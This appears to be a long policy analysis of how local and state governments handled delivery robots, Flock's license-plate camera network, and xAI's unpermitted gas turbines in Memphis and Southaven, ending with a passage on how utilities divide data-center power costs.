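San Francisco's cap and Toronto's ban had the largest effect on numbers. San Francisco never allowed more than nine robots, while Los Angeles, which has had permit rules since 2021, has more than 500 from Serve alone. Some of that difference would exist anyway, because Los Angeles is the second-largest food-delivery market in the country. But Serve grew out of a San Francisco test and built its business elsewhere, and Tiny Mile left Canada within months of Toronto's vote. Both policies protected local pedestrians partly by pushing the robots into other cities. Cities with strict rules also learned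 little about how robots behave in large numbers, since a test of three robots cannot reproduce a pile-up like Coco's.

Chicago changed the robots' routes and speed more than their numbers. The companies say their robots there cannot exceed 5 miles an hour, less than half the top speed of Serve's robots elsewhere. Software can enforce a speed limit or a no-go area at little cost, so companies have no strong reason to leave a city over such a rule. Keeping a curb ramp clear is harder, because the robot has to recognize the ramp and find somewhere else to wait. Companies would not put much work into this unless a permit penalized each failure.

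Fees for delivery robots are mostly still an idea. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (June 2026) reported that cities were exploring ways to get revenue and data from the companies. A flat annual fee would pay for some repairs without changing where robots stop. A per-minute charge for idling on the sidewalk would give companies a reason to move them. The robots already record their positions, so a city could calculate the bill if the permit required companies to share that data. San Francisco's code has required location data since 2018, for at most nine robots.

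## Flock's license-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras designed to record every passing car, whereas delivery robots film passersby mostly to find their way. Its main customers are police departments, so local officials can refuse the cameras, unlike robotaxis, which San Francisco could not refuse. But the cameras also form a national search system that no legislature designed. ACLU (2026), a critique by the American Civil Liberties Union, puts their number at more than 120,000, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

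### How the cameras recognize a car

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car, and software reads the plate. Flock's chief executive described the process in a company post, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Flock trains the software on plate designs from all 50 states, and the software gives each reading a confidence score. The system compares the plate with a "hotlist" of wanted cars, such as stolen ones, and alerts officers to a match unless the reading is doubtful. An officer is then supposed to check the plate by eye before stopping anyone.

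The cameras also store records of cars that are on no list, so police can look up where a car has been, even without its plate number. The software records a car's make, model, color, dents and bumper stickers, and an officer can search for a blue Toyota Corolla with stickers, or for cars that often travel together, according to KPRC (2026). Any user can put a car on a custom hotlist, even if nobody suspects a crime.

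### From one town's contract to a national search

A small purchase joins the national network in a few steps:

1. A police department rents some cameras. The police in Lockhart, Texas, wanted seven for $21,000 a year, but the council refused, as FOX 7 Austin's *City of Lockhart denies proposal to install Flock cameras* (2025) reported.
2. Flock stores every sighting, for 30 days under its original default. The department owns the data.
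3. The department decides which other agencies can search its cameras. If it opts into "national lookup", every other agency that has opted in can search them, and its own officers can search those agencies' cameras.
4. An officer in another state enters a plate and a reason. Some searches cover more than 7,000 camera networks, and none of them requires a warrant.
5. An agency without access can ask a member to search on its behalf. 404 Media, a technology news site, found police in Texas doing this for federal immigration authorities.

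The exchange in step three explains much of the network's growth. A town that rents seven cameras can search data from thousands, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. Few residents would guess how widely the data is shared. In Oxford, Ohio, 2,215 departments could see the city's data, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026).

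Private buyers also add cameras to the network. LOOKOUT's *As Local Governments Rethink Surveillance Tech, Advocates Worry* reported that the network receives data from cameras at Home Depot and Lowe's stores near Phoenix and from 62 cameras around the University of Arizona. KERA News (2024) reported that Flock put dozens of private cameras on city land in Fort Worth without permits, many at the request of neighborhood associations.

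### Contracts that never reached a vote

There seems to be no national count of how often councils voted before the cameras went up, but the ways around a vote are well documented. The usual one is to keep the contract small, since many cities require a council vote only above a certain amount. At Lockhart's price, a department could rent about 160 cameras for less than $500,000, which was Denver's threshold. Denver's council unanimously rejected a Flock extension, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. Mayor Mike Johnston then capped an extension at $498,500. In Arizona, police paid for cameras from their own budgets, or cities put the contracts on consent agendas, which councils pass without debate.

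Coralville, Iowa, held a council session "to learn about Flock" a month and a half after an official had signed the contract, according to emails in *All the Chief's Men*, by the activist site Have I Been Flocked. In Troy, New York, the council stopped payments, but the contract renewed automatically and the council sued, Freiberger reported in *Troy's License Plate Camera Crisis Caused By a Missed Deadline*.

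A 2023 Texas law added $1 to each car-insurance policy to fight the theft of catalytic converters. *Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026) reports that a state authority used the money to help agencies install at least 3,200 Flock cameras, a use lawmakers said they had never discussed. The Texas Tribune found that the grants covered the entire cost of El Paso's 150 cameras and Laredo's 165. Many local councils discussed or approved the grants, but a council has little reason to examine equipment it gets for free.

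Some cities have surveillance ordinances, which require a public review or a council vote before police adopt new technology, but these do little if the police decide when they apply. San Diego has a review process, yet its police quietly signed a one-year pilot in December 2025 of Flock Nova, which combines plate data with 911 calls, video and police records. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the department considered the pilot exempt from review. The department said it never used Nova and no longer plans to.

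Councils sometimes vote to keep the cameras. Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract 5 to 3 after the police chief said the department was leaving Flock's national database, the Oklahoma Gazette reported. The department probably made that concession partly because it needed the council's approval.

### Solved crimes and wrongful stops

Langley says Flock helps police solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. These are the company's own figures, and "helps" could cover anything from identifying a killer to confirming what detectives already knew. The total also doesn't show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras. The best independent support concerns car theft. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson 2026), a law professor's critical overview, notes studies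 suggesting that plate readers can reduce it. That is plausible, since the cameras can read a stolen car's plate when it drives past.

Flock reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but that figure includes only reported errors. An officer who notices a misread and drives on may never report it. A correct reading can also cause a wrongful stop if the hotlist is out of date. Langley gave the figure in response to a story about the wrongful stop of an automotive journalist, and stressed that an alert is only a lead. That leaves officers, who may believe they are approaching a car thief, as the final safeguard. In Cumberland, Rhode Island, the town council ended its contract with Flock after someone sued over a false arrest linked to the system.

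### Searches the buyers did not expect

In May 2025, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who, the authorities said, had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Sheriff Adam King said her family feared she would bleed to death and his office was trying to get her to a hospital. Even if that was the only motive, the office searched other states' cameras without asking a judge or anyone in those states.

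Immigration searches spread through the same sharing arrangements. Fuck Flock's activist page *ICE & Immigration Enforcement* cites a 404 Media report of more than 4,000 local searches linked to immigration enforcement. The Texas Tribune reported that immigration agents also accessed a Houston school district's data through out-of-state police departments that the district shared it with. In Mountain View, California, federal agencies accessed one intersection camera in 2024 through a national lookup setting that the city had not agreed to, although Flock says customers decide who sees their data. The city council unanimously ended the contract in February 2026, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026).

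Officers have also used the system to follow people they know. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes warrantless plate searches, had identified 27 cases of misuse in nine states by late July 2026. Langley argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such cases show the search logs work, because departments used them to find the culprits. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the share caught might be 95% or 5%. The ACLU is right that the number is unknown, and only an outside audit of a sample of searches could supply it. Without the logs, though, departments would probably have found fewer cases.

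### Illinois checks the logs

Since 2023, Illinois has barred sharing plate data with police who are investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. The Johnson County search in Texas prompted Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias to order an audit in June 2025, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Flock disputed the account of that search. By late August, the audit had found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection had access to Illinois cameras. The agency could access 80,000 cameras in total, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off the access but did not say that the agency had been looking for immigrants, according to Capitol Fax (2025).

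Flock had already paused its pilot programs with the border agency and with Homeland Security Investigations the week before. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) admitted that some of the company's public statements about federal agencies had been inaccurate. A state official with a specific law to enforce had taken about two months to expose a federal connection that the company had publicly misdescribed. Weeks later, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*, the same office found that the Forest Park police were sharing data with the border agency through a Motorola system. Because the data went through Motorola's system, replacing Flock with a competitor would not have prevented the sharing.

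Reporters and activists did similar work elsewhere by requesting search logs as public records. Flock then advised customers to turn off national sharing temporarily and promised new tools for redacting the logs, according to van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, which appeared on the same activist site as the Coralville emails. If departments redact the reasons for searches, outsiders will find it much harder to detect another case like Johnson County's.

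### What Flock changed

Flock has tightened its product several times since the Texas search:

- **July 2025:** It began blocking searches in California that contained words related to immigration or reproductive health care, according to a Flock Safety notice. It also offered departments an optional rule that officers enter a case code.
- **December 2025:** It required officers to pick an offense from a menu before every search, as Thomas (2025), in *Offense Type Dropdown*, announced.
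- **August 2026:** It cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and said departments could choose the offenses for which outsiders may search their cameras. By the end of the year, all police customers must use case codes and an audit tool that locks out users who search abnormally.

Flock also says California agencies can no longer share data with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake. This block is stronger than a word filter because officers can't get around it by typing a different reason for the search. The ACLU says officers defeated an earlier filter by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. A menu lets an officer pick an acceptable offense instead of the real one, and a case code helps only if somebody checks that the search belongs to the case.

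The shorter storage period would help everyone who drives past a camera, not only the people whom officers misuse the system to find. But existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* that dozens of cities and agencies had ended their relationships with Flock before it announced the August changes. Public criticism and lost contracts seem to have influenced the company more than its customers' own audits did.

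### A month of sightings and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police need a judge's warrant for many searches. Courts have generally held that police don't need one to use plate readers, because anyone can see a car on a public road. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that the amendment limits police searches of cellphone location histories held by technology companies, which gave opponents of the cameras a new argument.

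On October 1, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out drug evidence from a traffic stop that followed a search of Flock's database. A deputy had seen Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signaling and looked it up because it had a California plate. The database returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. The deputy then stopped the car, searched it and found methamphetamine. Hill ruled that police may not gather such a history without a warrant and use it "for any purpose whenever convenient" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

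Most rulings go the other way. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) covered one from September. In Norfolk, Virginia, a judge dismissed a lawsuit because cameras at fixed points don't follow a driver constantly, and the Institute for Justice has appealed. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning, calling each sighting a "snapshot" and declining to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later.

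The two judges disagree about when snapshots amount to tracking. Lewis is right that a few sightings reveal little, but 50 in a month can show where someone lives, works and worships. On that view, whether the cameras track people depends on how many there are and how long police keep the data, which vary from place to place. Hill's approach would probably still allow hotlist alerts, since they concern one car at one moment, and would be harder to apply to a department that keeps data for a week. None of these rulings binds other courts, so for now a driver's protection depends mostly on the state and the city.

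### What canceling a contract achieves

Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that had canceled contracts for plate readers or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. The count includes other makers' cameras but leaves out places that only paused or switched to another vendor. Flock says new city partnerships have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. TechSpot (2026) reported both that claim and a separate count of 165 cancellations in just under eight months. Together, the two figures would imply about 1,650 new partnerships, a third of the roughly 5,000 communities Flock says it serves. Flock has not published the number of new partnerships.

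Canceling can be slow. When Verona, Wisconsin, voted to stop using its three cameras, Flock told the city not to remove them, and officials covered them with trash bags, 404 Media reported. In Plymouth, the police chief unplugged the cameras, but a month after the city canceled, Flock still would not say when it would remove them, according to *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* by Feder (2026), a journalist whom the cameras had wrongly flagged. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council voted unanimously to request the removal of its 20 cameras, but the decision belonged to the police chief, according to GBH (2026). The chief had already suspended their use after an officer allegedly tracked a former partner.

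Residents of a city that cancels or refuses Flock's cameras may still drive past other agencies' cameras every day. The city of Newburgh, New York, canceled, but the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras. Columbia Heights, Minnesota, voted to leave while the county sheriff was proposing a countywide Flock contract, the Sahan Journal reported. Austin ended its contract in 2025, but the state police then put Flock cameras along its main roads. The state police may keep the data for a year, compared with the city's limit of seven days, according to Ban the Cams (2026), an activist summary of a newspaper report. In Norman, Oklahoma, all nine council members refused Flock, but the county sheriff has 20 cameras and homeowners' associations have others, according to 404 Media's *The Mayor Who Said 'No' When Flock Came to Town*.

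Denver replaced Flock with a rival, Axon, in March 2026, according to Breached.company (2026). The switch may change which partners receive the data, but police still have a record of where people drive.

Cancellations have more effect when neighboring governments make them together. Richmond, Virginia, is letting its contract end in 2027 partly because the tool is "less useful" now that other local governments have left. Departments joined for the shared data, so each departure can give those remaining less reason to stay. El Paso's council went further in September 2026, shutting down the city's 150 cameras and barring officials from installing more without the council's approval. That should prevent a repeat of the state grants, at least for cameras the city itself would run.

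Only a state can set rules for the sheriff, the state police and neighboring towns at once. Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted state money for Flock in August 2026, as The Texas Tribune was about to publish its investigation, and Plano soon switched off its cameras. Days later, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis banned Flock cameras from state highways, and Panama City and Live Oak then canceled their contracts. According to Fuck Flock, Washington State passed a law that limits data storage to 21 days, bans plate readers near clinics and places of worship, and forbids their use for immigration or reproductive-care enforcement.

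Florida's ban depends on who owns the land under the camera, so it doesn't cover cameras in a store's parking lot. A rule about what police may search for, like Washington's, can apply wherever the camera is. But enforcing it requires someone to read the search logs, as Giannoulias did in Illinois.

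## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

Illinois could cut off a federal agency's access to license plate data because it had a law against sharing the data and an official willing to enforce it. Memphis, Tennessee, could also rely on a law, the federal Clean Air Act, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major new source of air pollution. But when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought in gas turbines to run a data center there in 2024, the county officials who issue those permits decided that turbines staying less than a year didn't need one.

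### Who knew, and who got a vote

Memphis residents learned of the project on June 5, 2024, when the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced in *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) that xAI would put the world's largest supercomputer in a former factory. The local economic development agency and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that generates the region's electricity, had not yet approved it. Michigan Public reported that some officials at Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, already knew and had signed non-disclosure agreements, but that the news surprised City Council members and environmental agencies. KeShaun Pearson, leader of Memphis Community Against Pollution, said xAI had deemed residents "not even valuable enough to have a conversation with".

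xAI called the computer Colossus and used it to train its chatbot, Grok. The chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* says Colossus went live on August 8, 2024, "just 122 days after the announcement". Those two dates are only 64 days apart. If 122 days is how long the whole job took, work began in early April, two months before the public heard of it.

A data center often needs a council to rezone its land, but xAI moved into an existing building in an industrial area, which probably spared it that vote. Its electricity supply did require a vote, because TVA's board must approve any customer that wants more than 100 megawatts. MLGW had asked for 150 on xAI's behalf, enough for about 100,000 homes. In *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024), local groups objected that MLGW had obtained approval from neither its own board nor the City Council. MLGW (2024) replied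 that it had followed the law and that its role was "constrained to the provision of utilities", but it urged TVA to make xAI agree to reduce its demand when the grid was under strain.

There seems to have been no separate vote on water. MLGW's conditions included a plan for recycled water, and TVA officials said xAI had "met or exceeded" the conditions, according to the Memphis Flyer.

TVA's board unanimously approved the power for Colossus on November 7, 2024, three months after the computer went live. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that TVA had an obligation to serve MLGW, so "our answer will always be yes", though it could set terms. The Hoptown Chronicle reported that xAI committed to installing Tesla's Megapack batteries and to showing that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. These terms made it less likely that Colossus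 would contribute to a blackout on a very hot or cold day. But Colossus was already running on gas turbines, so the board was deciding how xAI would connect to the grid, not whether Memphis would host the computer.

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a private association with no duty to consult residents, recruited xAI, announced the project and then defended it in a campaign that included mailers to residents in June 2025. Route Fifty's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce’s push for Elon Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported that the chamber said it defends projects, not people. In a later version of its question-and-answer page, the chamber credited "unprecedented effective collaboration" from MLGW, TVA, the city and the county. Executives at those bodies were helping the project before the elected council could discuss it.

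### Why the computers ran on gas

xAI could install computers faster than the utility could connect them. A big customer has to apply to MLGW, which studies the effects on the local, regional and national grid before it offers a connection, and then someone has to build the equipment. In January 2025, five months after Colossus went live, MLGW was still working on xAI's first 150 megawatts, which required a new substation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was paying for it, which kept that cost off other customers' bills. In the meantime, generators and Megapacks powered the site.

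In December 2024, an xAI executive told business leaders at the chamber's annual luncheon that Colossus would grow from 100,000 AI chips to a million. The next month, Doug McGowen, MLGW's chief executive, told the City Council that the power system might not be able to support that growth, Fortune reported.

Whether the turbines needed a permit depends on whether they count as "nonroad engines", a category of portable machines that federal rules exempt as long as they stay in one place for less than 12 months. xAI's turbines arrived on trailers, and the company said they were temporary. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, treated them as exempt for 364 days. Its lawyer said the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department in several discussions that temporary turbines needed no permit.

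Such an exemption can be sensible, because a construction site that needs a generator for three months shouldn't have to wait longer than that for a permit. Green Building Law Update (2026), a law blog that expected xAI to win in court, described the turbines as a bridge until the grid connection was ready.

Opponents point to the law's definition of a stationary turbine as one that is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is mounted on a vehicle. A turbine parked for months beside a data center fits that description. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents xAI's opponents, told DeSoto County News that regulators normally use the exemption for something "you might tow behind a car". The turbines at xAI's later Mississippi site averaged about 18 megawatts each.

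A 12-month cap on each turbine also does little to limit pollution from the site, because a company can bring in new turbines as the old ones reach the cap. Neighbors would then breathe the exhaust for years.

### The benefits on offer

In June 2025 xAI said it had invested billions of dollars in Memphis, paid millions in local taxes and created hundreds of jobs. It was also spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a wastewater recycling plant, according to Fortune. The Daily Memphian reported that the company said it would not seek tax incentives for its expansion, so the city and county should receive the full tax on it.

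These are the company's own figures. The tax payments would be the easiest to check, since the city and county receive them. Hundreds of jobs is a small number for a customer that uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, but data centers employ few people once built, and the jobs at least went to a part of the city that had lost a factory.

The recycling plant could matter more in the long run because Memphis gets its drinking water from an aquifer, the Memphis Sand, and cooling Colossus with treated wastewater would leave more of that water for residents. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous online wiki, dates the plant's groundbreaking to August 18, 2025, a year after the computer went live. The batteries came sooner, perhaps because xAI itself depended on them, while the water plant mainly benefits other people. xAI was also talking with MLGW and TVA about ways to supply energy to the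 grid.

### The Shelby County permit

The strongest local objections were about air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The data center stands near other factories and a TVA gas plant, in a part of Memphis with historically Black neighborhoods. SELC obtained aerial photographs of the site and counted at least 35 turbines.

In July 2025 the health department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines, with pollution controls and monitoring. The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental group, appealed. They argued that xAI had run its temporary turbines illegally and that the county should therefore delay the permit.

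The county's Air Pollution Control Board heard the appeal on December 15. By then xAI had removed the temporary turbines, which helped its case, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". After seven hours the board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal, and SELC complained that the board had not considered the law on the merits.

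The permit improved matters in Memphis, since 15 turbines with controls replaced more than 30 without them. But it came nearly a year after Colossus went live, and the board never decided whether the first year had been legal. A ruling would have mattered because xAI was already running turbines without a permit a few miles away.

### Across the state line

xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis too, but the turbines that power it are just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025) shows that in May 2025 the company and the utility had discussed between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts for the new site, and that xAI had not made a final request. Within three months it was installing turbines in Southaven.

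Across the border, a different regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), made the decision. In July 2025 it wrote to xAI that the turbines were mobile because they would stay attached to trailers. It made the exemption "contingent" on their also being temporary, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The number of turbines then grew while others argued about whether they were legal.

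| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | MDEQ had told xAI it needed no permit |
| February 2026 | at least 27 | The EPA had issued a new turbine rule, and the NAACP gave notice that it would sue |
| May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP had sued and asked for an injunction |
| June 2026 | 57 | The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit |
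| July 2026 | 69 | MDEQ set dates for retiring the turbines |

On January 15, 2026, a month after Shelby County's board had accepted that the law was unclear, the EPA updated its pollution standards for gas turbines. Environmental groups said the rule's wording confirmed that temporary turbines need permits, the Memphis Flyer reported. If they are right, the clarification came 17 months after Colossus went live. Nearly two weeks after the rule, the news organization Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and filmed turbines still running, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents the NAACP with SELC.

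An ordinary aerial photograph shows how many turbines a site has, but a thermal image is needed to tell which are running. Such images were especially valuable in Southaven because xAI added turbines without first telling the state, and MDEQ said the company didn't have to. When asked in May 2026 whether there was any limit on how many turbines xAI could run without a permit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

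### Forty-one permanent turbines

xAI also applied for a permit to install 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Hundreds of people turned out to denounce the plan at a hearing in February 2026. Many complained about noise. The previous November, Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, who supports xAI, had relayed the company's assurance that it would fix the noise within days. Reporters could still hear the hum near homes less than a mile away just before the hearing, according to Mississippi Today.

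The state's permit board approved the plan unanimously on March 10. It met on an election day, nearly three hours' drive away, although opponents had asked it to move the hearing. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reported that no community member spoke in favor. But Mississippi Public Broadcasting explained that the board had little choice, because federal rules require regulators to approve a project that meets pollution standards, even if its neighbors oppose it.

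Opponents at that hearing were fighting the cleaner of the two sets of turbines. According to xAI's application, the 41 permanent turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, or about 1.1 tons per megawatt of capacity. Earthjustice estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines, with 495 megawatts, could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides alone, or 3.4 tons per megawatt, about three times as much. They could also emit up to 500 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. Both figures assume that the turbines run as much as they can, and one comes from the company and the other from its opponents. Still, the gap gives a rough idea of how much more pollution the exemption exposed neighbors to, since a permit would have required controls from the start.

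Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported that by November 2026 the total alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. That is about as much as one would expect from 69 turbines instead of 27, or slightly more than that.

### Why the air studies disagree

The NAACP says the Memphis area, which includes Southaven, is failing the federal standard for smog. xAI says the area officially meets it. Both can be right, because an area's official status changes only when the EPA redesignates it, which can take years after its air gets worse. The distinction matters for the permit because the NAACP argues that MDEQ's rules required xAI to obtain offsets, meaning cuts in pollution from other plants nearby, to make up for its emissions.

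The two sides also judge the evidence by different standards. MDEQ's modeling found that the permanent turbines would keep within federal and state standards. xAI told an appeals court in October 2026 that monitoring data and its experts' modeling showed the temporary ones had not caused violations either. A University of Tennessee study linked the earlier use of turbines to more pollution in Greater Memphis, according to Particle.news' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI’s 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*. Pollution can rise without crossing a legal limit, so the study doesn't contradict xAI, but people can still become ill at levels below the limit. The NAACP cites an independent estimate that the permanent turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million a year in health damage, even with pollution controls.

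Smog is also hard to trace to one plant, because it forms downwind as nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. A monitor beside the turbines could miss most of it. Such questions are best settled before construction, when regulators can require modeling and reject or change a design. Because of the exemption, nobody had to do this for the temporary turbines, which were the dirtier ones.

### The lawsuit

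The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued in April. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the unpermitted turbines from running while the case continued.

The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June and asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. The department argued that if the federal government chooses not to enforce the act against a plant, nobody else may. If courts accept that argument, residents will lose the power to sue when they need it most, after regulators have declined to act.

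The government also cited national security, because the military uses Grok. By October, xAI was telling the appeals court that the armed forces relied on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". It said an injunction would in effect stop Grok from working and cost the company billions of dollars, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Much as Uber became too big to ban by signing up riders who would complain, xAI became hard to shut down as the customers depending on its turbines grew to include the Pentagon. An injunction would have been much easier to grant in the summer of 2024, when Colossus had just started and Grok had few users outside Musk's social network.

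On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown, of the federal court for northern Mississippi, let the government join the case but not end it. The government then filed a claim asking her to declare that the suit could not go on over its objection. On October 30 she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules, and that citizens who sue for penalties are acting for themselves, not exercising the government's power (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

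xAI's best argument is that it asked the regulator, got an answer in writing and relied on it. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its view but said that the court was not bound by it. This is hard on a company that asked first, and firms may be less willing to consult regulators if their answers offer no protection. But if a state agency's letter could excuse a company from federal law, any state that wanted a data center badly enough could write one. The judge could still take the letter into account when setting a penalty.

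The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge treated the whole plant as one violation, the maximum penalty for a year would be about $45 million. If she counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, it would be about $1.2 billion. Only the second figure is large compared with the $20 billion data center xAI is planning in Southaven.

### The schedule for removing the turbines

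MDEQ had meanwhile agreed on a timetable with xAI. Its order of July 30, 2026, required the company to start retiring the 69 temporary turbines on August 18 and shut down the last by July 14, 2027. Under the order, 13 may run longer than the 12 months their exemption allowed, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for the extension because supply problems were delaying the permanent turbines. As in Memphis, the computers had arrived before their permanent power supply, and people nearby had to live with the temporary turbines during the delay.

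The order has still done more than any other step to reduce the number of turbines. By mid-October xAI had shut down and removed nearly a dozen, which would leave just under 60. The lawsuit probably helped, since the state had set no limit on the turbines before the NAACP sued. But the timetable suits the company, because most of the units don't have to be removed until the following spring.

MDEQ has not changed its policy because of Brown's ruling. A spokeswoman said the agency was not a party to the case, the order did not bind it and the litigation was not final, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI.)

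The agency has been stricter about water. In July 2026 its staff discovered that xAI had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits meant to keep debris and chemicals from washing off construction sites. The agency sent two notices of violation in August and said each would carry the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, or 244 days at that rate. That would be about 0.03% of the cost of the planned data center, and a company might willingly pay more than that to start building several months earlier.

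Neighbors have also sued over the effects on their lives. Southaven residents filed a class action over the noise in June 2026 on behalf of 10,000 people (Constantin, 2026, *Musk's xAI and SpaceX hit with data-centre noise lawsuit*), and neighbors of the Memphis site filed a federal class action in September. xAI says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines. In October it offered to buy homes near the Southaven site. That would help owners who want to leave, but not renters or families like that of Devan Jenkins, who told the February hearing that the family had lived in the area for five generations.

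In November the state permit board heard a challenge to the 41 permanent turbines and upheld its decision to allow them, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and her ruling could be appealed either way. The temporary turbines may well all be gone before a court reaches a final judgment on whether any of them should have been running. An order to switch them off would then come too late, and only the claim for penalties would remain.

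## Who pays for the power plants and lines that data centers need

xAI paid for its own substation in Memphis and ran gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection. Most data centers leave it to utilities and power companies to build the lines and plants, and those firms recover the money through electricity bills. A household's share depends on how regulators divide costs, how a regional power auction works, and whether the data center uses as much electricity as its developer promised. State commissions and federal regulators settle these questions in proceedings that few customers follow.

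### How a utility divides its costs

A utility that answers to a state commission sets its rates in roughly three steps:

1. It adds up a year's costs, including fuel, wages, repairs, a yearly portion of what it spent on equipment, and a profit on the money it invested.
2. It divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. For plants and lines, it usually looks at how much each class uses when the grid is busiest, because those hours determine how much equipment the grid needs.
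3. It divides each class's portion by the electricity it expects to sell to that class, which gives the rate.

The commission reviews these steps and can change them. Suppose a utility spends an extra $10 million a year on a line that only a new data center needs, and the data center accounts for 10% of peak demand. If the line's cost is divided among all customers by their share of peak demand, the data center pays $1 million and everyone else pays $9 million.

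Regulators can keep other customers from paying for equipment that serves only one data center, such as a substation next door, by billing the data center directly. The cost of high-voltage lines that strengthen the grid for a whole region is harder to assign, because nobody can say exactly how much of it one customer caused. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven states had passed $4.3 billion of 2024 data-center connection costs to customers in general.

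### How an auction raises everyone's price

All seven of those states are at least partly in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Many utilities there no longer own power plants. PJM makes sure there are enough plants by holding a capacity auction, in which it pays plants to be available in a future year. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts offers from the cheapest up until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts gets the same price, set by the most expensive offer it needed.

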